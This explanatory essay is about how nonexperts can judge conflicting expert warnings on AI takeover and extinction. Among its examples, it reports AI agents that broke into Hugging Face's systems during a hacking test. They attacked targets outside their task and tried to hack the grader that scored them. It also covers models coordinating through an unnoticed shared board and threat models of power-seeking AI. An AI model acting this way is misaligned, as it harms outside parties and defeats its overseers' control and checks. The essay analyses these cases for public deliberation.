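# How nonexperts and policymakers should weigh AI risk warnings from prominent figures

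## Who is warning about AI, and what exactly do they claim?

Since 2023, many well-known people have publicly warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or kill people on a vast scale. They include Nobel laureates, heads of companies that build the most capable systems, researchers who study how to keep those systems safe, and a number of actors, musicians and politicians. Others with equally strong credentials dismiss the warnings. Few of the legislators, officials and voters who hear both sides have the training to settle the technical dispute themselves.

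Speakers use some key terms loosely. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as an unrecoverable collapse. In an *AI takeover*, AI systems pursuing their own goals hold decisive power and people cannot stop them. A takeover might leave most people alive, and extinction could happen without one, for example if a terrorist used AI to design a virus.

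Many speakers also quote a *personal probability of catastrophe*, often shortened to "p(doom)": the chance, in that speaker's own judgement, that AI will lead to disaster. It is a degree of belief, since there are no past cases to count. The number means little until the speaker adds which disaster, by what date, and on what assumption about how people will behave in the meantime. That last assumption can swamp everything else, as a simple decomposition makes plain (the upright bar means "given"):

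P(catastrophe) = P(careful) × P(catastrophe | careful) + P(race) × P(catastrophe | race)

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objects to using a single figure for the risk of catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments choose to do. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% if companies build AI carefully and 30% if they race, and thinks the two courses equally likely. Her overall figure is 16%, but she could honestly quote any of the three numbers in an interview.

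### The speakers

The scientific authority behind the warnings comes largely from the founders of deep learning, the technique in which layered networks of adjustable connections learn patterns from data. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for this work, and Hinton later won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. Hinton and Bengio warn about AI, but LeCun is not deeply concerned, as Forlini (2026) notes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

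Hinton and LeCun differ sharply in their reasons as well as their conclusions. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports on a November 2026 lecture in Toronto where Hinton admitted that he and his peers had spent their careers assuming that networks cleverer than people would be a good thing. He now thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is closer than he had believed, and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He pointed out that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. LeCun bases his argument on current systems. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (Park Ji-eun, 2026) reports that he called an AI takeover science fiction when speaking in Seoul in October 2026. He argued that, outside mathematics and software, these systems replay knowledge that people have already accumulated. He also argued that progress comes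 gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful AI can appear overnight.

Company heads form a second group, and some of them warn about the technology they are building. Besides Amodei, the most prominent are Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind; Elon Musk, whose businesses include the AI developer xAI; and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Jensen Huang led Nvidia, which designs the chips that most AI developers use, until he resigned in the autumn of 2026, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang says he ‘would be honored' to return as CEO*. These people see unreleased systems, and they have a great deal of money at stake.

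Safety researchers are less famous, and the public tends to hear of them through their employer's name or a widely shared post. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training AI on human ratings, told the Toronto audience that he saw a high risk of a takeover within three years. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives".

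The last group is people the public knows for something unrelated to AI, such as Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and the musician will.i.am. The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. Some company heads are trained scientists, and many signers of open letters are eminent in fields that only partly involve AI, such as law, climate science or nuclear policy.

### Two short statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* for public figures to sign. The statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and groups that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice this concern and to show how many experts already shared it. They listed Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis and Amodei under "AI Scientists", and Altman under "Other Notable Figures"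 with Bill Gates, the congressman Ted Lieu, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and the climate scientist Alan Robock.

A sentence that so many different people can sign has to leave a lot out, and this one gives no probability, date, remedy or account of how extinction would come about. The missing mechanism troubled Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches machine learning. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) wrote a week after the statement that he respected Hinton and Bengio but could not see how AI could lead to human extinction, and that he would talk to people who thought it could. He also passed on a separate complaint about priorities from the linguist Emily Bender, who regards talk of doom as a distraction from harms such as discrimination and surveillance.

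The second statement, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, was much more demanding. In thirty words, it called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). Hinton and Bengio signed again. Other signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Fry, will.i.am, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, formerly the most senior officer in the American armed forces. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate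 safety measures first.

Reports of how many people signed vary with the date. Daily Sabah's *Prince Harry, Meghan join hundreds urging AI superintelligence ban* put the number at more than 700 on the day of release. By the end of the month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, from the organisers at the Future of Life Institute, put it at almost 65,000, including eight Nobel laureates. Anyone could sign, so the larger figure is better evidence of public support than of expert opinion.

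Signing the first statement, from 2023, also does not commit anyone to a halt. Amodei signed it, but in November 2026 he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Amodei's call to slow down

The most detailed warning from the head of an AI company followed an accident. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use. They did so during a test of their hacking skills. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and the company discovered this only after the break-in.

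On Saturday 12 September, days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for the industry to slow down, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Amodei (2026) had already set out the dangers at length in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. There he also attacked "doomerism", by which he meant a belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk.

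Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. The first was that since roughly the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. He feared that this process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that had no bearing on their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small, but he argued that an equally misaligned swarm (one whose goals were as much at odds with what its makers intended) with greater abilities could have done catastrophic harm. He worried that in six to twelve months such a swarm might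 be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to this. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The plan does not involve halting the training of new models. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them. He believes that now, with today's models to study,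 even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly supported the essay. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Altman said AI progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and that OpenAI accepted the embedded evaluators. Musk reposted the essay with the words "Dario is right". Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. However, each had a different idea of who should do the checking. Musk had suggested that competitors test one another's models, arguing that officials lack the technical understanding. Hassabis had proposed a standards body, probably paid for by the industry, modelled on the organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

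Zuckerberg responded on 15 September that every company already has a strong incentive to build well-behaved agents, because people will not want agents that fail to do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He added that companies face "significant liability" for harm, and that Meta had held back its own agent, Muse, for several months without asking rivals to do the same. Yet he shared one of Amodei's worries and urged companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people rather than to racing towards recursive self-improvement (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*).

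Huang, still Nvidia's chief executive at the time, spoke at a conference the same day. He said that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws and called the choice between speed and safety a false one. Amodei had told the same conference that businesses were using perhaps 5% or 10% of the value that existing AI could offer, which suggests that they could still get much more out of AI even under a complete freeze.

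The market argument is strongest when the customer is the one harmed. It is weaker for the case that started the dispute, in which the agents harmed an outside company during a test, before any customer could refuse them. Liability partly makes up for this weakness if the damage is small enough for the liable company to pay for.

Other critics accept that AI is dangerous but distrust the people warning about it. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but asked why anyone should let the industry police itself.

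### Four kinds of claim in one warning

In much of this argument, people are addressing different claims, because a single warning can combine a fact about present systems, a forecast, a value judgement and a policy proposal. Amodei's essay contains all four, and assessing each one requires a different kind of knowledge.

| Kind of claim | In Amodei's essay | Knowledge that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
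| Fact about present systems | OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack their grader | Computer forensics, access to the company's logs, research on how training shapes behaviour |
| Forecast | In 6–12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the internet | Network security, measurement of AI progress, skill at forecasting |
| Value judgement | A lower risk of catastrophe is worth a slower arrival of AI's benefits | No technical field settles it |
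| Policy proposal | Embedded evaluators, limits on the rate of progress, talks with authoritarian states | Regulation, competition law, diplomacy, methods of verifying agreements |

LeCun does not deny that the attacks happened, but he has his own explanation for them. He told Forlini that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and had got out because their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them, were leaky and badly designed. Poor containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not whether they were following their instructions. Much of the forecast depends on that question, because better sandboxes might be enough for a system that follows instructions but would be a weak defence against a far more capable one that was working against its makers.

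Amodei was careful to write about what a swarm *could be capable of*, and he attached no probability. His window runs from about March to September 2027, but if no giant botnet has appeared by then, he will not strictly have been wrong, since a system can be capable of something and never do it. His position gives him an unusually good view of how fast AI is improving, but no special insight into how well the internet's defenders would respond or what an outage would cost.

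A Turing Award confers no authority on the value judgement. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, which implies that a delay would mean more deaths from disease. A cancer patient and a healthy parent of small children could accept all his facts and forecasts and still disagree about how long to wait, without either being mistaken.

The September objections were mainly to the policy proposal. In their replies to Amodei, Zuckerberg and Huang disputed the need for a coordinated slowdown, and Huang also disputed the need for new laws. Nadella and Karpf objected to leaving the industry in charge. Most of these critics were not disputing that AI is dangerous. LeCun's disagreement extends to the forecast and the explanation of the facts.

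Breaking a warning down this way shows listeners where they don't need to defer to the speaker. Citizens can weigh values for themselves, and a legislator can ask a competition lawyer whether rival companies may lawfully agree to slow down. But on how AI systems behave and what they will soon be able to do, almost everyone is a *novice*, a person who lacks the knowledge to judge the matter directly, however able or powerful they are otherwise. Hinton and LeCun both know far more about neural networks than the officials who must act on their advice, but they contradict each other, so a novice still has to decide how much to believe each of them.

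## Can a nonexpert tell which expert to trust?

Philosophers have long discussed this question. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether someone who is not a doctor can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) set the terms of the modern debate with a harder version, the *novice/two-expert problem*, in which two apparent experts contradict each other and a novice has to decide which one to believe more.

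Suppose a town owns a steel bridge with a crack in one girder. An engineer tells the council that the crack is growing and could bring the bridge down within a few winters. A second engineer says the crack is decades old and harmless. None of the councillors can check the stress calculations or learn how to before the vote.

### Trusting people whose reasons you cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons. He thought people could still gain knowledge this way, as the councillors would if they happened to believe the right engineer. Goldman wanted to show that laypeople could rely on more than luck when choosing which expert to trust.

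The councillors need to find out something about the engineers before deciding which one to believe. Some philosophers hold that we may believe what people tell us unless we have a reason not to, but following that rule would mean believing both engineers. Goldman gives an example of how much difference knowing about a speaker can make. You are sitting in a parked car with your eyes shut while a man nearby describes the passing traffic. You have no reason to doubt him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold.

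Jurors routinely make this kind of check. They did not see the crime, but they can learn whether a witness was there and whether her eyesight is good. Similarly, the councillors may have reason to think that one engineer's argument is better than the other's, even though they could not follow either engineer's argument.

Goldman defines an expert as someone who has a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to answer new questions in it, whether or not they have a reputation for expertise. If two people disagree about most of a field's main questions, the one who is largely wrong is not an expert in this strict sense, however well she knows the literature. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word for people who know the evidence and the state of the debate. Hinton and LeCun are both experts in the strict sense on how to build neural networks, but they cannot both be experts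 in that sense on whether AI will escape human control, because they disagree about it.

### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can look at: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who certify expertise, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

If the two engineers debate in front of the council, many of their statements will be *esoteric*, Goldman's word for statements whose truth only experts can check. The councillors may still notice that one engineer answers every objection while the other repeatedly fails to. Goldman regards this as a sign of greater expertise, though an inconclusive one. Quick, polished answers are a much weaker sign, because a well-coached speaker can give them without knowing more.

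The council could also ask other engineers. Agreement among ten of them would be strong evidence if they had inspected the bridge separately, but it would add nothing to their old professor's opinion if they were just repeating it.

A credential such as a licence shows that other experts were satisfied that the holder had mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental, so it is only as reliable as their judgement. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who questioned how much expertise lay behind the mental health profession's many credentials. Even reliable credentials are more useful for exposing impostors than for settling a disagreement between two people who both hold them.

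An expert's interests are often the easiest thing to discover. The first engineer's firm might sell repairs, or the second might have passed the bridge as safe five years ago. Goldman reports a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies had paid for. The gap justifies caution about company research, but it does not show which conclusions were false, since companies may prefer to sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well. A bias that a whole profession shares is harder to spot, because comparing its members will not reveal it.

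Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. For example, only someone who knows astronomy can now assess the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check it. Someone who repeatedly gets such claims right must know something that novices do not, especially when so many answers were possible that luck is a poor explanation. Novices can then extend their trust to people whom that expert has trained or vouches for. But novices often cannot find out an expert's track record. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the courtroom to research an expert witness's past cases.

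Goldman does not say how to combine the five sources of evidence when they conflict, and he calls his conclusion a cause for "neither elation nor gloom".

### Judging experts by how they behave

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Elizabeth Anderson (2011) starts from the problem that voters have to support or oppose policies that rest on research they cannot follow. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the Web can judge which scientists are trustworthy and whether the trustworthy ones agree.

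Anderson breaks trustworthiness into three parts, including expertise and honesty. She ranks expertise on eight levels, which include, from lowest to highest, laypeople, science graduates, scientists from other fields, scientists trained in the field and leaders of the field, who may hold prizes such as the Nobel. The weight a person's word deserves rises most steeply over the top three levels, which begin with scientists who regularly publish research in the field. Reasons to doubt someone's honesty include money from interested parties, past fraud, cherry-picked data and misrepresentation of opponents.

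Her third part, *epistemic responsibility*, means being answerable to other inquirers. It counts against people if they avoid peer review, take their ideas to the press before making their case to experts, or keep repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. She imagines a man who denies evolution and says that there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist lists a series of them, leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the man repeats his claim. You can see that he has not answered the palaeontologist without knowing anything about whales. If he had replied that two of the animals on the list were reptiles, he would have been wrong but would still have passed this test, which doesn't detect bad arguments.

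Anderson's criteria overlap with Goldman's on credentials, interests and agreement among experts, but she has no separate test of past predictions, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence available. Goldman's novice wants to know which of two experts to lean towards, whereas Anderson's looks for a consensus, and Anderson advises her to suspend judgement until one forms. That is reasonable for a citizen following a scientific debate from a distance, but the council can't wait for a consensus because it has to decide whether lorries may cross the bridge tonight.

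Anderson tests her criteria on climate science, using little more than Wikipedia. She quickly finds a survey in which 97% of the climatologists who actively publish on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to it. She also finds the Oregon Petition, with a claimed 31,072 signatures against the consensus. *Scientific American* sampled 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher among them. Anyone can check the signers of an open letter about AI in the same way.

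People who can apply such criteria may still apply them selectively. Anderson describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, who showed people photographs of supposed climate authors with excellent credentials. When the author called global warming a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When an author with the same credentials called the risk low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second accepted him. Anderson blames the state of public debate and thinks reform could improve it. Others think the problem is more fundamental.

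### Fields where only experts can recognise experts

How well a novice can judge which experts to trust depends heavily on the subject. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field *obvious* if outsiders can see whether its experts succeed. If a mechanic claims to have fixed a car that would not start, the owner can check by turning the key. Aeronautical engineering is also obvious in this sense. Nguyen can barely understand what its practitioners write, but he can see that planes rarely crash, which gives him grounds for trusting the profession's licences and journals too.

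In a *subtle* field, outsiders cannot tell good work from bad. Nguyen, for example, cannot tell a good proof in number theory from machine-made garbage. A subtle field can still gain credibility through a link to an obvious one. Few people can check particle physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and everyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link a *cognitive island*. His likeliest examples are morality and the arts. He also describes "cognitive swamps", where tests exist but are so obscure that for a time the field is effectively an island. His example is high finance, and his evidence is the collapse of the mortgage bubble.

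The philosopher Michael Cholbi concluded that only non-experts need advice from moral experts, and that non-experts have no way to identify them. Nguyen disagrees, because most people who seek advice already know something. If a student repeatedly comes to see that her teacher's arguments are better than her own, she has good reason to think that he understands more than she does.

But the student is using her own judgement to choose her teacher. If that judgement is poor, she will probably choose someone who makes it worse, and then choose still worse advisers. A member of the Ku Klux Klan looking for a moral guide is unlikely to choose a good one. Nguyen calls this trap a *runaway echo chamber*, and people can fall into it without being lazy or dishonest. Because people rely on their own judgement to identify experts, two sides on an island with very different starting points will recognise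 different ones, so no panel can settle their disagreement.

### The case for giving up the problem

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, extends the pessimism to ordinary science. He agrees that Goldman's criteria are sensible and that people use them, but he argues that in a persistent dispute a novice cannot apply them reliably without the expertise she lacks.

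To weigh agreement among experts, a nonexpert has to know whether they formed their views independently enough. Scientists rightly rely on one another, and how much they should varies by field. To compare experts' interests, she has to know whether competing for grants distorts research as badly as taking a company's money. People on both sides of a dispute can have credentials. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, was an ally of the campaigners who spread doubt about established science. Even a mechanic's track record is far from complete evidence. If your new brake pads work, that shows he is good at fitting brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing.

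Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when an expert makes judgments in someone else's field. Levy thinks a novice who chooses between disagreeing experts is at least as unreliable as an expert who does this.

Levy thinks people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the leading universities trusts the professors they appoint, just as someone who trusts a partisan news channel trusts the guests it introduces as experts. The second person is worse informed because she started out trusting a worse source, and checking credentials more carefully would not fix that. Levy would therefore put the effort into institutions. When traders could no longer rely on personal reputation, societies developed trade associations, stock exchanges and legal standards so that strangers could do business safely. He thinks public knowledge urgently needs an equivalent.

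Some evidence suggests that novices are less helpless than this implies. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) draws on a review by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier of how people judge what others tell them. People tend to ask whether the speaker had access to the facts, has been right before, agrees with the majority and has an incentive to be careful. These criteria are close to Goldman's, and people use them without being taught. But the paper also notes that people depart from them systematically, often along social and cultural lines, and Levy could reply that he never denied that people use the criteria.

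In *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann argues that laypeople can identify experts by knowing how science selects its members, though he is sceptical about most of the usual tests. He thinks that debating skill is nearly worthless as evidence, because a quack may perform as well as a real expert, and that track records help only in fields that make predictions outsiders can check. But laypeople can know that science, when it works properly, selects its members through training, open competition, rewards for critical thinking, and agreement among independent judges. They can therefore treat working scientists as at least minimally expert and follow what the large majority of them accept. They should withdraw that trust if they learn that a field has stopped meeting these standards, as Soviet biology did under Trofim Lysenko.

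Levy would object that dissenters always accuse the mainstream of this sort of corruption, and that a novice cannot tell whether they are right. This objection is strong when outsiders have only the field's own word to rely on, but much weaker in Nguyen's example of aeroplanes, because their safety gives outsiders a reason to trust the engineers that doesn't depend on already trusting them.

Levy accepts that some track records are easy for anyone to read, but he argues that disputes they could settle do not last, because people would already have used the records to settle them. That is plausible for a dispute as old as the one over climate change, but much less so for a young one, in which new evidence arrives every month and few people have gone back to check who predicted what. Someone listening to warnings about AI probably has more to gain from checking the records than Levy's argument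 implies.

Grundmann's method, however, requires a large majority. It cannot help much when the scientists themselves are divided.

### Authorities or advisers

The right way to choose between experts also depends on what a novice should do with their opinions. Grundmann regards experts as *authorities*. He thinks that once novices have identified an expert, they should set aside their own reasons on the question and adopt the expert's judgement, because the expert has seen more evidence and reasons better from it.

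Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, who developed this idea, support it with an argument about accuracy. Zagzebski illustrates it with studies in which the task is to predict which light will flash next. Suppose the light is green 75% of the time and red otherwise, in random order. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People tend to choose green on about three-quarters of their turns, in the hope of catching the reds, and so they are right with probability

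0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

or 62.5% of the time. A patient who now and then overrules a doctor who knows better will, on this view, lower her own success rate in the same way.

Jennifer Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, rejects both the argument and the idea behind it. Zagzebski herself raises the case of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and says that the patient may then stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the advice seems absurd only when the patient compares it with everything else they know about pills, which they were supposed to have set aside. She adds that complete deference is not the most accurate policy, because a person who defers except when they know the expert is wrong will do better than one who always defers. When two authorities contradict each other, a novice cannot adopt both judgements, and choosing between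 them requires weighing one against the other.

Lackey would treat experts as *advisers*, whose testimony we weigh with the other evidence, though it is sometimes strong enough to decide the matter alone. Jurors already do this when the prosecution and the defence each call an expert. Lackey argues that even a juror who knows nothing about gunshot residue may still have evidence about how reliable the forensic scientist is, which she can weigh.

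Advisers must also be able to answer questions. In one of Lackey's examples, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer, relying entirely on a brief word from a competent colleague. The diagnosis is correct, but she could not explain or defend it, and Lackey thinks she was wrong to assert it flatly. By the same standard, a famous person who signs a warning about AI but cannot say how the danger would arise is only passing on somebody else's opinion.

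Lackey is too optimistic in one respect. She points out that a novice can tell who explains things clearly, listens well and keeps an open mind, even when she cannot tell who is right. These qualities are useful in an adviser but are weak evidence of being right. As Grundmann notes, people have successfully taught astrology and phrenology. Lackey has the better case about disagreement, though. A patient whose doctors all agree should do much the same thing on either view, but the councillors have to weigh their two engineers' conflicting opinions, as does anyone listening to Hinton and LeCun.

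### How well the tests fit AI risk

Bridges suit these tests fairly well. AI takeover and extinction suit them badly, as a comparison of three conditions shows.

| Condition | Why a novice needs it | Safety of a bridge | AI takeover or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Without visible outcomes, there is no track record to check | Many similar bridges, with known repairs and failures | None on the catastrophe itself, some on nearer claims about what AI can do |
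| Settled training | A credential means little unless the certifiers know what competence consists of | Degrees and licences in structural engineering | Degrees and prizes for building AI, but no comparable licence for foreseeing whether people can control it |
| A recognised field | A novice has to know whose agreement counts | Structural engineers | Open to dispute: machine learning, computer security and forecasting all have a claim |

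AI engineering gives nonexperts feedback, since anyone can see whether its products work. Levy remarks that he has little hope of understanding how a large language model functions but can easily tell when ChatGPT has broken down. In Nguyen's terms, this makes AI engineering an obvious field, and working chatbots are excellent evidence that leading researchers and companies know how to build such systems. They are not evidence for those experts' opinions about takeover. Nguyen extends trust from reactors to particle physics, but reactors would not work if the physics behind them were badly wrong. Today's chatbots would work equally well whether Hinton or LeCun is right about superintelligence, so their success does not favour either man's forecast.

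Precautions can also remove the evidence that would show which expert was right. If the council strengthens the bridge and it stands for another fifty years, both engineers can say they were right. If governments slow AI down and no disaster follows, Amodei and his critics will both be able to say so too.

Anderson's criteria give little help with the central dispute. Hinton and LeCun both rank at the top of her hierarchy of expertise in deep learning, and there is no expert consensus on AI takeover for a citizen to accept. Her warning about people who go to the press before their peers is also hard to apply, because so many people on both sides argue through essays, interviews and conference appearances.

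The tests work better on some parts of a warning than on others. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in can examine logs using established methods. A forecast of what AI will be able to do within a year can soon be checked, if it is precise enough. How long to wait before acting is partly a moral question, and may well lie on one of Nguyen's islands, where it takes expertise to recognize an expert.

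Experts also propose policies. *Judging Expert Trustworthiness* separates believing experts from following their recommendations, and argues that following them presents novices with additional problems. A councillor who believes that the bridge is weak may still not know whether to close it, strengthen it or set a weight limit, and an engineer's knowledge of steel does not cover how each option would affect the town's shops.

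All this makes AI risk more like one of Nguyen's swamps than an island, so people can make it somewhat easier for novices to judge the experts. The outside evaluators that Amodei proposes would produce records that novices could compare with what the companies and their critics had said beforehand. Levy similarly calls for new institutions. Novices would then need grounds for trusting the evaluators, however.

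## Can a nonexpert check the arguments?

Most of the evidence on Goldman's list is about the experts, whereas the experts' arguments are about the bridge or AI itself. A councillor who could follow all of the engineers' reasoning would not have to decide which engineer to trust.

### Following an argument and watching one

An expert's case usually mixes esoteric statements with *exoteric* ones, Goldman's word for statements a novice can check, now or later. Suppose the second engineer tells the council that the crack already appears in a photograph from 1985. Any councillor can look at the photograph and see that the crack is old. He also says that the girder carries too little load for the crack to grow, which the councillors understand but cannot check. When he adds that the stress intensity factor is below the threshold, most of them do not even understand him. They also cannot easily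 tell how well his evidence supports his conclusion, because it takes an engineer to judge whether an old crack is safe.

Goldman calls a novice's justification *direct* when she has good reason to believe an argument's premises and to believe that they strongly support its conclusion. This is difficult when the premises are esoteric. Her justification is *indirect* when she watches how the experts argue and concludes that one of them probably knows more. For example, if one engineer can answer every objection, she might infer that he knows more and that his conclusion is therefore more likely to be true.

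Either inference can go wrong. An engineer may know more about bridges and still be mistaken about this crack, and a polished performance may owe more to coaching than to expertise. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people will pay highly for it, as in courts where each side hires its own experts. Well-known speakers on AI have heard the usual objections many times, so a quick reply may show only practice.

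A more useful check is to write down an objection and see whether the reply answers it. For example, LeCun's point about leaky sandboxes does not settle whether OpenAI's agents were following instructions, and a nonexpert can notice this without knowing how to build a sandbox.

### Four premises for alarm

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out a detailed version of the argument that AI could take over. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they would gain from having power over people. His argument has six steps. By 2070:

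1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion.
5. This will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
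6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, so multiplying the six figures gives the probability of the whole. He arrived at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised his estimate to more than 10%. The result is very sensitive to small changes in the inputs:

0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05  0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

A reader who thinks each step is 60% likely ends up with a probability of about 5% for the conclusion, and one who thinks each step is 80% likely ends up with about 26%. Few nonexperts could justify choosing 60% over 80%, or the reverse.

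Four premises are enough to show who can check what.

| Premise | Who can check it now | How far checking gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Companies are building AI systems that make plans and outperform people at more and more tasks | A novice, in large part | Anyone can try the products and read about their results, though not about unreleased systems |
| 2. Developers cannot reliably give these systems the goals they intend, or find out what goals they have | Experts | A novice can read about failures but cannot tell how easily developers could prevent them |
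| 3. Capable systems with the wrong goals would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal | Experts, for today's systems only | Researchers can test current models, but a far more capable one might behave differently |
| 4. Such systems would succeed, and people could not reverse it | Nobody yet | There are no cases to examine |

Nonexperts are better able to check the comparisons that speakers use to support the later premises. Hinton's remark that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones resembles an argument that Carlsmith discusses. In that argument, humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so people should be wary of building anything more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but points out two weaknesses. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of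 mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. Readers can assess both objections without knowing machine learning. The comparison is still a reason for caution, but the objections leave it far too weak to make disaster look certain.

### Four premises for calm

LeCun has argued on Lex Fridman's podcast that people can manage the catastrophic risks of AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break what he and other guests said into premises. This section applies the same test to the main premises of his case.

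| Premise | Who can check it now | How far checking gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Throughout history, people have found countermeasures to new technologies | A novice, in large part | History books are open to anyone, but they cannot show that the pattern would hold for a disaster that allows no second chance |
| 2. Breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody gains a lasting, decisive lead | A novice, in part | Anyone can compare when rival companies released similar systems, but only insiders see what they are holding back |
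| 3. AI will improve gradually enough for people to correct faults as they appear | Experts, for the recent past only | Researchers can measure how fast AI has been improving, but the future pace is a forecast |
| 4. People's own AI assistants will be at least as clever as any hostile AI, and will block its attacks as a spam filter blocks junk mail | Nobody yet | Spam filters work, but nobody has tried this against a superintelligence |

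Both arguments start with premises that a nonexpert can investigate and end with one that nobody can check. Anyone who dismisses the warning because its last step is speculative ought to be just as doubtful about LeCun's reassurance. Refuting a single premise would defeat the argument for alarm, but it would not show that AI is safe, because AI might be dangerous in some other way.

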